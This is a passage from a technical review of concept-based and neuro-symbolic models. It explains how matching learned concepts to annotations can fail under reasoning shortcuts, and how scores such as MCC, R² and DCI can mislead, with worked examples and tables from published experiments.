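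Whether this matters depends on how the features are used. Khemakhem and colleagues distinguish weak identifiability, where training determines the features only up to a linear map, from strong identifiability, where only their order, scales and offsets remain undetermined. Weak identifiability may be enough for a classifier trained on the features, since the boundaries between classes transform along with the features. They cite a method for finding causes as a case where it isn't enough. The method tests whether observed variables are independent of the learned ones, and it fails completely after a rotation because those independences hold only for the true variables.

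### Is recovery "arbitrarily difficult"?

The number of possible mappings gives one reason to take this informal remark by Bortolotti and colleagues seriously. Marconato and colleagues note that the number of deterministic concept maps grows doubly exponentially with the number of concepts. The number of exact ones grows far more slowly:

| Concepts | All maps | Lossless maps | Exact maps |
|---|---|---|---|
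| 2 yes-or-no concepts | 256 | 24 | 8 |
| 3 yes-or-no concepts | 16.8 million | 40,320 | 48 |
| 4 yes-or-no concepts | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 2.1 × 10¹³ | 384 |
| 2 ten-valued digits | 100¹⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ | 9.3 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 2.6 × 10¹³ |

For two digits, only about one map in 10⁴² is lossless, and an even smaller fraction of the lossless maps are exact, although training doesn't pick maps at random.

The phrase is correct as a claim about the worst case. The uncertainty left after seeing the units can be as high as it was before, as in a network that gives the same output for every image. Even among lossless models, the number of annotations needed for an arbitrary scrambling grows as 10ᵏ for k digits, so no upper limit holds for every model.

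The sentence is false for some models that aren't disentangled. A classifier that merges 8s and 9s doesn't meet the definition, yet matching labels the other eight digits correctly and reaches 90% accuracy. Some models that mix concepts are even easier to decode than a disentangled one. Suppose we know that each output is a sum of multiples of the two digits plus a constant, modulo 10, as in C₁ = (G₁ + G₂) mod 10. Then the three annotated pairs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are enough to determine every coefficient. An exact correspondence requires ten pairs, because any permutation could have renamed the values. In practice, though, the researcher doesn't know which formula the network uses.

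Marconato and colleagues make the argument more precise in their overview. They argue that matching learned concepts with annotations after training works only if the model has identified the true concepts up to reordering and invertible relabelling. They consider this unlikely to happen by chance, because identifiability is hard to guarantee. They conclude that matching cannot work when a network merges concepts, for instance by outputting 6 for two different digits. The two papers share several authors and the overview cites the earlier one on this point, so it is not independent support. But the overview replaces "difficult" with a definite condition, which is correct for one-to-one matching. The condition doesn't rule out joint decoders, which can still recover the concepts after a lossless failure.

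Whether a failure can be lossless depends on the network. In the digit experiments of Bortolotti and colleagues, one classifier with ten symbols reads each image separately, so lossless failures are impossible. A consistent classifier either gives every digit its own symbol and can be matched exactly, or gives at least two digits the same symbol and permanently loses the distinction between them. In their Clevr task, the network reads four properties from each object, with 96 possible combinations, so it could also scramble colour, shape, material and size together without losing any of them.

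## How often does matching fail in trained models, and what does that cost?

In trained models, whether matching works depends heavily on the task. Bortolotti and colleagues trained six kinds of model, then matched the learned concepts to the annotations. On MNIST-Add, the matching recovered nearly all the digits for most models. On MNIST-SumParity and a task with Clevr scenes, it failed for every model they tested, including several with a label F1 of 0.99.

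The models differ mainly in how they get from concepts to a label:

- DeepProbLog (DPL) receives the correct rule and learns only to recognise the concepts.
- Deep Symbolic Learning (DSL), the system of Daniele and colleagues, learns the concepts and a table of labels together. It handles uncertain concepts with fuzzy logic.
- DPL* is a version of DSL that uses probabilities instead of fuzzy logic.
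- bears* learns a table and a first classifier in the same way, then freezes the table and trains more classifiers to work with it. Averaging over the classifiers should make the model less confident about concepts that the labels don't determine.
- The concept bottleneck model (CBNM) follows the design of Koh and colleagues, but without concept annotations. For the digit tasks, its inference layer has weights for every pair of output symbols.
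- The self-explaining neural network (SENN) multiplies each concept by a score from a second network and adds up the results. A third network reconstructs the image.

Each digit task has 42,000 training pairs and 6,000 test pairs, and both sets cover all 100 combinations of digits. The Clevr task has 6,000 training scenes with two to four objects each. Its three classes follow rules such as "there is a large cube and a large cylinder". An object detector first cuts out the objects, so the models process them one at a time.

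Bortolotti and colleagues trained each model with five random seeds and averaged each of four scores over the seeds. They computed the concept F1 after using the Hungarian algorithm to match learned concepts to annotated ones, based on Pearson correlations in the test data. For the inference-layer F1, they translated annotated concepts into the model's symbols and tested the layer on all 100 digit pairs or, in Clevr, on 100 random combinations of concepts.

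| Task | Model | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Collapse | Inference-layer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Add | DPL | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | rule supplied |
| | CBNM | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| | DSL | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| | DPL* | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| | bears* | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| | SENN | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| MNIST-SumParity | DPL | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.36 | rule supplied |
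| | CBNM | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| | DSL | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| | DPL* | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| | bears* | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| | SENN | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.53 |
| Clevr | DPL | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.57 | rule supplied |
| | CBNM | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| | DPL* | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.01 |

If we count a concept F1 of at least 0.90 as a success, matching succeeds for four of the six models on MNIST-Add, none of the six on MNIST-SumParity and none of the three on Clevr. Bortolotti and colleagues call bears* the only exception on MNIST-Add, but SENN's concept F1 is also below 0.90. The researchers chose MNIST-SumParity for its many shortcuts and MNIST-Add for its lack of them, so these results don't give failure rates for concept-based models in general.

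### Digits merged by parity

A pure parity model should have a concept accuracy of 0.20, a concept F1 of 0.07, a collapse of 0.80 and a table that is correct for about 52% of digit pairs. DSL matched the first three values exactly, and its table was correct for 51% of pairs. DPL* had a slightly higher concept accuracy of 0.22. This is also consistent with a parity model, because the two symbols tend to be matched to "1" and "2", which make up 21.7% of the standard MNIST test set.

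The measured collapse of 0.80 also confirms that the formula counts the ten single symbols rather than pairs of digits. If it counted pairs, a parity model would use 4 of the 100 possible pairs and have a collapse of 0.96. With ten symbols and five runs, every average must be a multiple of 0.02. All the published values for the digit tasks are, apart from some 0.01s that are probably zeros rounded up.

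Supplying the parity rule reduced the merging, but DPL still used only 6.4 of the ten symbols on average. After matching, each symbol can be right for only one digit, so accuracy can't exceed 0.64 if the digits are equally common. A classifier that always gave the same symbol to the same digit would reach this limit. DPL's accuracy was 0.47, so it must also have given different symbols to different images of the same digit.

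### Failures with little or no merging

SENN used all ten symbols on MNIST-SumParity, but after matching it got only 53% of the digits right. A classifier that uses all ten symbols and always gives the same digit the same symbol would have reached 100%, so SENN must have split images of the same digit across several symbols, which renaming the symbols can't fix.

SENN can still predict the labels because its second network usually computes the scores from the image, so information about the digits can reach the label without passing through the concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute SENN's unusual result to the higher capacity of its inference layer and note that SENN doesn't satisfy the assumptions of their theory.

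Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) report a similar failure for Logic Tensor Networks, a system that receives its rules in advance, in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*. On a task about patterns of coloured shapes, its collapse was 0.00 but its concept F1 was only 0.35, so a low collapse score is not evidence that the concepts are right.

The bottleneck model's good result on MNIST-Add depends on an entropy term in its loss, which rewards the network for using all ten symbols about equally often. Without this term, the label F1 stays at 0.98 and the collapse is only 0.08, but the concept F1 drops from 0.99 to 0.74 and the inference-layer F1 from 1.00 to 0.37.

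MNIST-Add has no shortcuts for a network that reads each image separately, so another condition of the identifiability theorem must have failed. The model may not have reached the best possible likelihood, since its average test log loss was 0.26, compared with 0.11 for the version with the entropy term. Extremality may also have failed, in which case the layer would read digits from the exact probabilities of several symbols rather than from the most probable one. Label F1 alone does not distinguish the two versions.

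### Reading the learned rules

A bad match also makes the learned rules unreadable. Bortolotti and colleagues show the bottleneck model's confusion matrix and table of labels before and after matching. On MNIST-Add, the reordered confusion matrix is almost perfectly diagonal, and the same reordering turns the learned table into the ordinary table of sums. On MNIST-SumParity, no reordering can make the confusion matrix diagonal, and only about half the labels in the reordered table are correct.

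Suppose a parity model has one symbol for odd digits and one for even digits, and the matching names them "7" and "4". Given a 3 and a 5, the model uses the entry for (7, 7) and correctly outputs "even". But someone checking how the model handles these digits would look at row 3, column 5, an unused entry that may well be "odd". If it is, they would conclude that the model has learned a wrong rule, even though it always gets this case right.

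On Clevr, the inference layer's F1 of 0.01 means that almost every label was wrong. The matching is probably not the only reason. Bortolotti and colleagues say that their randomly sampled concept combinations fall outside the layer's training data, so the layer might do badly on them even if the concepts were named correctly.

### Correcting concepts by hand

Bortolotti and colleagues say that shortcuts make it harder to correct a model's concepts, but they didn't test this experimentally. Their inference-layer score comes close to such a test, because they compute it by giving the layer the annotated values, as a user would by correcting both digits by hand.

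By this measure, perfect corrections would lower DSL's label F1 on MNIST-SumParity from 0.94 to 0.52, and DPL*'s from 0.99 to 0.50. On MNIST-Add, where the names are right, they would raise the bottleneck model's label F1 from 0.98 to 1.00.

Correcting a single digit can also do harm. Suppose a user of the parity model with the symbols "4" and "7" replaces one output with the true digit. If all digits are equally common, the true digit is a 4 or a 7 in 20% of cases, and the label is then right. In the other 80%, the user selects a symbol that the network never outputs. If the table entries for that symbol are random, half of those labels are right. Overall, the label is right about 60% of the time, which is worse than if the user had left the output unchanged.

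### Unfamiliar data

To test how models handle new combinations, Bortolotti and colleagues trained the bottleneck model on a version of MNIST-SumParity that left out pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one, then tested it on those pairs. For some models, they added concept labels, which give the true digits for the images, or rule labels, which give the correct answer for pairs of annotated digits.

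| Extra labels | Label F1, familiar pairs | Label F1, new pairs | Inference-layer F1, familiar pairs | Inference-layer F1, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Rule | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Concepts | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.69 |

Without extra labels, the model did much worse on the new pairs than random guessing would. One possible reason is that two-thirds of the familiar pairs have an even sum. A layer that predicts "even" for any unfamiliar pair would get every new pair wrong, because all of them have odd sums.

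Concept labels fix the names of the symbols but provide no examples for the missing part of the table, so the label F1 on new pairs rose only to 0.40. The labels did, however, let a person read the table and find the wrong entries.

More surprisingly, rule labels made no difference on their own. If the layer had learned the parity rule for all pairs and the classifier always chose one definite symbol, the classifier could get the familiar pairs right only by preserving every digit's parity or flipping every digit's parity. Either way, it would also get the new pairs right.

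The classifier may instead have divided its probability between several symbols, and a layer of learned weights can respond differently to such a mixture than to definite symbols. The results for the version with both kinds of labels also suggest this. On new pairs, its label F1 was 0.97 when it started from the images, but its inference-layer F1 for annotated digits was only 0.69, with large differences between runs.

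In their earlier benchmark suite, Bortolotti and colleagues trained five models on computer-generated traffic scenes, then tested them under a new rule that lets an ambulance cross a red light in an emergency. DPL's label F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.62. The other four models also got worse, by 9 to 46 percentage points. Before the change, their label F1 had been between 0.60 and 0.93, but none had a concept F1 above 0.61.

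### Which remedies helped during training

Bortolotti and colleagues also tried to prevent these failures in the bottleneck model and DPL*. On MNIST-SumParity, they added concept labels for two more digits at a time, until all ten had labels. They combined this with rule labels or with one of three methods that need no extra labels:

- An entropy term, like the one in the bottleneck model, rewards even use of the symbols.
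- A reconstruction term makes the network rebuild the image from its concepts and style variables.
- A contrastive term rewards the network for giving the same concepts to an image and to cropped, recoloured or blurred copies of it, and different concepts to other images.

Concept labels improved all the scores. Rule labels didn't help, and none of the other methods improved the concept F1 or the inference-layer F1, even with all three combined. Contrastive learning did consistently reduce collapse. The results on Clevr were similar.

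Reducing collapse isn't enough, because a network can use all ten symbols without separating the digits. For example, it might divide the odd digits among five symbols by how slanted the handwriting is. The labels would still be correct, and the entropy term would be satisfied. This may be why the entropy term made a large difference to the bottleneck model on MNIST-Add, where every sum also constrains the digits, but little on MNIST-SumParity, where the concept F1 was 0.09 with the term and 0.08 without it.

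The failure of reconstruction seems to conflict with the theory, under which reconstruction should remove every joint reasoning shortcut here. Perhaps the network stored the digit in the style variables, which would violate one of the theory's assumptions. The reconstruction term also had a weight of only 0.01 in this experiment, so it may have had little influence on training.

In their overview, Marconato and colleagues recommend preventing collapse partly because the concepts can then be renamed. For a model with only as many symbols as there are digits, preventing collapse is necessary for renaming, but SENN's result shows that it isn't sufficient. They also warn that remedies can work against each other. For example, smoothing discourages the network from being certain about any concept, whereas concept labels and reconstruction encourage certainty.

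Another remedy they discuss is to train on a second task that uses the same concepts. In their example, a model learns sums from a few pairs of digits, which leaves several ways to misread the digits. Telling the model whether the first digit is larger than the second rules out only some of these. Giving it the product of the digits as well as the sum leaves only the correct reading.

### How many concept labels are needed?

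Even many concept labels may help little if they cover only a few values. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a bottleneck model on the biased parity data with full labels for two of the ten digits. Its concept F1 was 0.07 and its collapse 0.80, the same as for a pure parity model. When they added labels step by step, the first two digits they labeled were 3 and 4. If they used the same two here, that would explain the result, because a network can output "3" for every odd digit and "4" for every even one without contradicting any label.

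In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) needed only one labelled image per concept. Their network represents each image as a point, and a concept's prototype is the average position of its labelled image and altered copies of that image. The network rates a concept as more likely the closer a new image is to its prototype.

The method then combines these probabilities with the rule. If two digits add up to 10, the possible pairs include (1, 9), (2, 8) and (3, 7). When the images lie close to the prototypes for 2 and 8, the pair (2, 8) gets the most weight, and training moves the network's predictions towards it. On sums of two digits with the same parity, digit accuracy was 96%, compared with 27% for a method that searches the same possible pairs without prototypes. On small sudoku boards made of handwritten digits, it was 99%, compared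 with 32%.

With prototypes, every symbol has a name from the start, so no matching is needed. However, the method receives the correct rule, so these results don't show that one image per concept would be enough for a model that also has to learn the rule.

### Background knowledge instead of concept labels

*Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) uses general knowledge about which concepts can occur together, such as the statement that a traffic light isn't red and green at the same time. Suppose a network gives "red" a probability of 0.6 and "green" 0.5, and treats them as independent. The probability of both is then 0.30. If violating this statement has a penalty of 2, the training objective multiplies that probability by e⁻², which reduces it to about 0.04.

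Because the penalty is soft, a mistake in the background knowledge does limited damage. If the model ruled out every violation, one false statement could exclude a combination that really occurs, and the model could no longer learn from examples of it.

The penalty has the most influence early in training. Once the network is certain about its concepts, the objective gives the same value to every solution that predicts the correct labels, even one that violates the background knowledge. Song and Hoehndorf tested the method on driving images and digit tasks with fixed rules. They conclude that it helps only if the background knowledge resolves an ambiguity that the labels do not. In MNIST-SumParity, any two digits can occur together, so background knowledge about which digits can occur together would not stop the network from giving a 3 and a 7 the same symbol.

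## Can a high score after matching be trusted?

Researchers often take a high score after matching as proof that a model has learned the right concepts. One such score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the average absolute correlation of the matched pairs. Khemakhem and colleagues write that a high MCC means the true variables have been recovered. In 2026, Joshi and colleagues tested this inference and found it can be badly wrong. This matters because MCC is widely used. Of the 62 papers they reviewed on recovering hidden variables, 25 relied on MCC, nine on a regression score called R² and two on a score called DCI.

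### Encoders built by hand

When a trained model gets a surprising score, the cause could be the training or the score itself. Joshi and colleagues ruled out training as a cause by not training anything. They drew random values for the ground-truth concepts, which this literature calls factors, and computed the units from them with a fixed formula, such as "unit 1 is twice factor 3". They therefore knew what each encoder (the part of a model that produces the units) preserved, mixed or lost. Most tests used five factors and 1,000 examples, and they averaged the results over five runs.

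They looked for two kinds of error. A false positive is a high score for units that don't correspond to the factors, and a false negative is a low score for units that do. Most of the errors they found come from what the score measures, so adding examples doesn't remove them. The exception is the score for random noise, which falls as the sample grows.

### Correlated factors

A small example shows why MCC can approach 1 for mixed units when the factors are strongly correlated. Take two factors z₂ and z₃ with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, and two units that mix them:

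ẑ₂ = z₂ + 0.5 z₃

ẑ₃ = 0.5 z₂ + z₃.

The covariance of z₂ and ẑ₂ is 1 + 0.5ρ, and the variance of ẑ₂ is 1 + 0.25 + ρ. The correlation of the correct pair is therefore

corr(z₂, ẑ₂) = (1 + 0.5ρ) / √(1.25 + ρ).

Similarly, the correlation of z₃ with ẑ₂, the wrong unit, is (0.5 + ρ) / √(1.25 + ρ). The other two pairs give the same values by symmetry.

| ρ | Correct pairs | Swapped pairs | Gap | Gap for perfect units |
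|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.894 | 0.447 | 0.447 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.945 | 0.756 | 0.189 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.989 | 0.955 | 0.034 | 0.1 |

The units follow the same formula in every row. The score rises only because the factors become more correlated, so adding some z₃ to z₂ changes z₂ less. Strong negative correlations between the factors have a similar effect. The correlation of the correct pairs falls to 0.866 at ρ = −0.5, then climbs back towards 1 as ρ approaches −1.

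A model can completely lose the difference between the two factors and still score well. If both units output z₂ + z₃, each unit's correlation with each factor is √((1 + ρ)/2), which is 0.97 at ρ = 0.9.

In Joshi and colleagues' larger simulations, encoders that mixed their factors reached an MCC of up to 0.97, and the inflation grew with the number of factors. With ten factors, the score depended mainly on how correlated the factors were rather than how severely the encoder mixed them.

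*Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023) shows that many concept labels are highly correlated in a collection of annotated bird photographs that researchers often use to test concept-based models.

### Missing and scattered factors

Joshi and colleagues also built encoders that kept some of ten independent factors perfectly and dropped the rest. MCC was 1.0 even when only one factor was left, because the matching could make only one pair with a single unit and the researchers averaged only over matched pairs. Dividing by the number of factors instead would give 0.1.

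That correction can be too harsh, though. In an electrical circuit, voltage equals current times resistance, so a model with one unit for current and one for resistance has lost no information. Yet it would score only 2/3 on the three quantities.

MCC can also be too low. Joshi and colleagues encoded each factor in several units, for example as its sine and its cosine. Each factor can be recovered from its units together, but the matching pairs it with only one of them. MCC was about 0.85 with two units per factor and about 0.65 with ten.

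Suppose the width of a joint space is spread evenly over its range, and each of ten units outputs 1 when the width falls in its own tenth of the range and 0 otherwise. Together the units locate the width to within a tenth of the range. But the units that correlate best with the width, those for the narrowest and widest tenths, have an absolute correlation of only 0.52.

### The score of pure noise

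If the units are random numbers that have nothing to do with the factors, the true correlations are all 0. The measured ones are not, and the matching picks out the largest. With n examples, a chance correlation is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√n. The probability that a normal variable lies more than t standard deviations from 0 is roughly e^(−t²/2). Among m units we therefore expect about one to lie beyond t when m · e^(−t²/2) = 1, which gives t = √(2 ln m). The best of m chance correlations is then about

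√(2 ln m / n).

If there are many more units than factors, each factor can be matched to its own unit with about this correlation, so the MCC of noise is roughly the same.

Joshi and colleagues report an MCC of 0.83 for noise when there are half as many units as examples, and about 0.95 when there are equally many. The formula doesn't explain scores this high. For the 0.83, they give a floor of 0.48, which corresponds to ten units and 20 examples. They say the formula underestimates the score in small samples, but an exact calculation for normal data gives an even lower value. With 20 examples, the best of ten chance correlations averages about 0.42, and no one-to-one pairing can score higher than giving every factor its best unit.

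With four examples, noise would be expected to score roughly 0.83. Four examples would be left if the researchers computed MCC only on the 20% of the data they set aside for testing, but they describe such a split only for scores that require training a predictor. Noise does score well above zero in small samples, but probably by less than the published figures suggest.

They advise against trusting MCC when m/n is above 0.1. This rule is too simple, because the floor depends on ln m and n separately:

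| Units (m) | Examples (n) | m/n | √(2 ln m / n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 64 | 500 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 4,096 | 400 | 10 | 0.20 |

The last row is typical of work on language models, where a layer may have thousands of units but researchers may have only a few hundred annotated examples. An MCC of 0.25 would be almost meaningless there, but 0.9 could not be due to chance.

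### Do R² and DCI do better?

R² measures how well a regression can predict each factor from all the units together. It is the share of the factor's variance that the regression explains on new examples, averaged over the factors. The DCI disentanglement score also starts by predicting each factor from all the units, but then asks how much each unit contributed to each prediction. If pᵢⱼ is the share of unit i's total importance that goes to factor j, and there are d factors, the unit's score is

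Dᵢ = 1 + (Σⱼ pᵢⱼ · ln pᵢⱼ) / ln d.

A unit's score is 1 if the unit matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score is the average of the unit scores, weighted by each unit's importance.

| Test | MCC | R² | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed units, strongly correlated factors | up to 0.97 | about 1 | near 0 |
| One of ten independent factors kept | 1.0 | about 0.1 | disputed |
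| Noise, half as many units as examples | 0.83 | near 0 | moderately raised |

R² measures how well a linear regression can recover the concepts from all the units together. The regression can undo any invertible linear mixture, so R² is 1 for both perfect units and thoroughly mixed ones. Joshi and colleagues recommend R² for correlated factors, and it looks like the most reliable of the three, but a high R² can't show whether unit 1 should be labelled "bone spurs".

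R² also stays high after some harmless omissions. When one factor was the cube of another, dropping it hardly changed the score, because the regression could predict it from the factor that remained. When the dropped factor depended on two others together, like the voltage in the circuit, R² fell even though the encoder had lost no information. Joshi and colleagues conclude that no current score detects this kind of redundancy. The drop may be partly due to the regression, since a sufficiently flexible one could learn to calculate voltage by multiplying current by resistance.

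DCI gives mixed units a low score, which is appropriate if the goal is to name them. In the example with ẑ₂ and ẑ₃, a linear regression recovers each factor by giving one unit twice as much weight as the other. The importance shares are therefore 2/3 and 1/3, and the disentanglement score is 0.08 at every value of ρ. Joshi and colleagues count such low scores as false negatives because the units have lost no information, and they note that the scores are hard to distinguish from those of a useless encoder.

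Their account of how missing factors affect DCI is inconsistent. They prove that with unlimited data the score stays at 1 however many factors are missing, but they write in a graph caption that it declines steadily. The scaling of the importances could explain the difference. In their proof, a factor that no unit can predict has an importance of zero and drops out of the average. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) scales the importances for each factor to add up to 1, even if no unit can predict it. If only one unit is left for ten factors, it has an importance of 1 for each of them and scores 0. The same encoder can therefore get a DCI score of 1 or 0, depending on the scaling.

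Extra units also make scores harder to trust. When Joshi and colleagues increased the number of linearly mixed units from 1.5 to 10 per factor, the DCI score rose from about 0.42 to 0.80, although every unit still mixed the factors. Perhaps, with so many random mixtures, a few come close to a single factor and the predictor relies on those. In another test, where the extra units were nonlinear combinations of several factors, R² collapsed.

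DCI can also be too strict about small impurities. Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke point out in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) that a unit can get a low score even when it represents one factor well and all the others equally poorly. For example, a unit with 82% of its importance for one of ten factors and 2% for each of the other nine scores only 0.62.

A perfect result can be trusted under certain conditions. Eastwood and colleagues combine disentanglement with two other scores: completeness, which is 1 if each factor depends on only one unit, and informativeness, which is 1 if the predictions are perfect. They prove that each unit equals one factor up to its sign, once both have the same scale, if all three scores are exactly 1, there are as many units as factors, and the predictor is linear. A similar result holds for invertible nonlinear predictors, provided a unit has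 zero importance only when the predictor ignores it. Some popular measures of importance don't guarantee this. The proofs also don't cover a model that scores 0.95 on all three.

### What to report with the score

One can reduce the effect of chance by choosing the pairing on one half of the data and scoring it on the other, as Khemakhem and colleagues did. Pacchiardi and Dutta (2022), in *Score Matched Neural Exponential Families for Likelihood-Free Inference*, call the scores on the two halves the in-sample and out-of-sample MCC. Suppose there are 4,096 units of pure noise and 400 examples. The chosen pairs have correlations of about 0.29 on the 200 examples used for matching, but an average absolute correlation of about 0.06 on the other 200. If we keep the signs from the first half instead of taking absolute values, the average on the second half is close to 0.

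Splitting the data doesn't help with correlated or missing factors, because they affect both halves equally.

Joshi and colleagues also recommend reporting the score of a random encoder with the same numbers of units, factors and examples. A simple alternative is to keep the real units and shuffle the annotations among the examples, which breaks every true relationship between units and annotations but leaves each unit's distribution unchanged. For correlated factors, a more demanding baseline is to mix the annotated concepts and score the result. If the mixed concepts score 0.97, a model's score of 0.97 is not evidence that its units are separate.

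It also helps to report the gap to the second-best pairing. In the example with ẑ₂ and ẑ₃, the gap is only 0.034 at ρ = 0.9, although the average correlation is 0.989. Even perfect units have a gap of only 0.1 at ρ = 0.9, so a small gap doesn't prove mixing. It is best to compare the measured gap with the gap for perfect units, which depends only on the correlations among the annotated concepts.

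The full similarity matrix contains information that the average hides. A missing factor may appear as a row without any high score, and a scattered one as a row with several moderate scores. To judge the effect of correlated factors, we can compare the matrix with the correlations among the annotated concepts. Perfect linear units would reproduce those correlations except for order and sign. At ρ = 0.9, the mixed units correlate at 0.955 with the wrong factor, while perfect units would correlate at 0.9. Regressing each unit on all the factors at once makes the mixing much more obvious. For ẑ₂, the regression gives coefficients of 1 and 0.5 at every value of ρ, although estimating them takes more data when the factors are strongly correlated.

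### Concepts with a few distinct values

Joshi and colleagues didn't study discrete factors, which they name as a limitation. Most concept-based models have discrete concepts, such as digits, colours, or the presence of bone spurs, so the study's results don't apply directly to them. But similar errors are easy to construct with discrete concepts.

Suppose that bone spurs and a narrowed joint space each occur in half of the patients, and that the two concepts agree in 95% of them. A model has two identical units that both detect bone spurs perfectly. Matching assigns one unit to each concept, with correlations of 1 and 0.9, so MCC is 0.95 and the average concept accuracy is 97.5%. But because the two units always agree, the model can't identify the 5% of patients who have only one of the conditions.

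Rare values cause another false positive. *Truecluster matching* (2007) describes a clustering method that randomly labels one of 100 examples an outlier. Two runs will usually choose different outliers. Matching the groups to maximise overlap then pairs the large groups with each other and the outliers with each other, so the runs agree on 98 of the 100 examples even though both outliers are arbitrary. Similarly, a unit that fires at random for 1% of X-rays agrees with the annotations for a condition that affects 1% of patients about 98% of the time. The F1 score for the condition would be close to 0.

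Accuracy after matching also has a chance level above zero. A classifier that assigns ten symbols to images at random should be 10% accurate before matching. With 100 test images of ten equally common digits, choosing the best renaming of the symbols raises the average to between 21% and 27%. The average stays below 12% with the 12,000 images in the digit tests of Bortolotti and colleagues, so chance had little effect on their concept scores.

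Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested discrete concepts with hand-built units. They generated 3,000 examples with five correlated yes-or-no concepts. In the pure version, each unit output a random number between 0.95 and 1 if its concept was true, and between 0 and 0.05 if it was false. In the impure version, they divided each range into 16 intervals and used the choice of interval to encode the other four concepts, so a single unit reveals all five.

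This barely changes the correlations. In both versions, each unit has a correlation of more than 0.99 with its own concept, and the rest of the matrix changes by only a few hundredths. The DCI score fell from 99.99% to 99.50%, while the researchers' own measure, the oracle impurity score, rose from 4.7% to 22.6%. The impurity score compares how well each unit predicts every concept with how well the true concepts predict each other, so it doesn't penalise a unit for correlations among the concepts themselves.

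Rounding the outputs to 0 or 1 would erase the hidden information, but many models pass the unrounded values to the inference layer. To see whether this matters, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained two concept bottleneck models on images of simple shapes, one that passed on its concepts as probabilities and one that used unbounded numbers. The two had similar concept and label accuracy, but the model with unbounded numbers had much higher impurity. When they replaced randomly chosen concepts with the correct values, label accuracy rose for the model with probabilities and dropped significantly for the other.

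## What if there are more learned units than concepts?

Suppose radiologists have marked three concepts on a set of X-rays, but the model has 50 units. The similarity matrix then has three rows and 50 columns. The matching still gives every concept its own unit and maximises the total score, but with k concepts and m units, m − k units stay unpaired. Three concepts can be matched to 50 units in 50 × 49 × 48 = 117,600 ways.

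Adding m − k rows of zeros makes the matrix square. These dummy rows add nothing to any total, so they don't affect which units the real concepts get. A unit paired with a dummy row has no name. The Hungarian algorithm can also run on the real rows alone, which takes at most about k² · m operations, or 256,000 for four concepts and 16,000 units. The proof from the final prices still works, because the algorithm starts every column price at 0 and raises only the prices of paired columns. Unpaired columns therefore add nothing to the sum of the prices.

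Gordon, Levi and Gilboa (2026), in *SCoCCA*, used the matching to name directions in the image vectors of CLIP, a network that represents images and texts in a common space. They computed the average vector for each of 500 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They scored every direction against every average by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) and applied the Hungarian algorithm to the scores. Their formula requires a one-to-one match between all directions and all classes, which is possible only if there are as many directions as classes. It also sets no minimum score, so a direction that resembles none of the classes would still get a class name.

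### Letting a concept stay unmatched

To avoid forced names, we can add one dummy column per concept, all with the same score t. A concept paired with a dummy column stays unmatched and adds t to the total. The best matching never includes a pair that scores below t, because moving that concept to a free dummy column would raise the total.

The threshold can also change the names of units that score well above it. In the knee matrix, unit 1 scores 0.90 for bone spurs and 0.85 for the joint space. Unit 2 scores 0.80 for bone spurs, and unit 3 scores 0.70 for hardened bone. The best matching depends on t as follows:

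| Threshold t | Bone spurs | Joint space | Hardened bone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 | Unit 3 |
| 0.70 to 0.75 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 | – |
| 0.75 to 0.90 | Unit 1 | – | – |
| Above 0.90 | – | – | – |

At a threshold of 0.78, keeping the first two pairs gives a total of 0.80 + 0.85 + 0.78 = 2.43. Leaving the joint space unmatched frees unit 1 for bone spurs and raises the total to 0.90 + 0.78 + 0.78 = 2.46. The joint space is therefore left unmatched, even though its score of 0.85 with its original unit is above the threshold.

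If that isn't what the researcher wants, they can forbid all pairs below the threshold and give the dummy columns a score of 0. At 0.78, the matching then keeps both pairs, because their total of 1.65 is higher than 0.90.

With many units, the threshold also has to exceed the best correlation that noise would produce.

### Matching two versions of a model

Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, used dummies to compare two versions of a language model called Tulu-3, one trained on example answers and the other trained further on which answers people prefer. For each version, they grouped 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) by the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, and treated each group as a concept. They therefore matched one model's concepts with the other's rather than with annotations, so a good match suggests only that a group survived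 the further training.

The cost of pairing two groups is low if they contain the same tokens. Specht and colleagues set the cost of pairing a group with a dummy to 0.0025, so that groups without a good partner could stay unmatched. In layer 14, the best matches mostly made sense. The groups labelled "Month names" in the two versions matched each other at a cost of 0.00013. Layer 15 had more unmatched groups and some strange pairs, such as "Name beginnings" with "Equality symbols" at a cost of 0.00007. Another language model wrote these labels, so a strange pair may be due to a bad label rather than a bad match.

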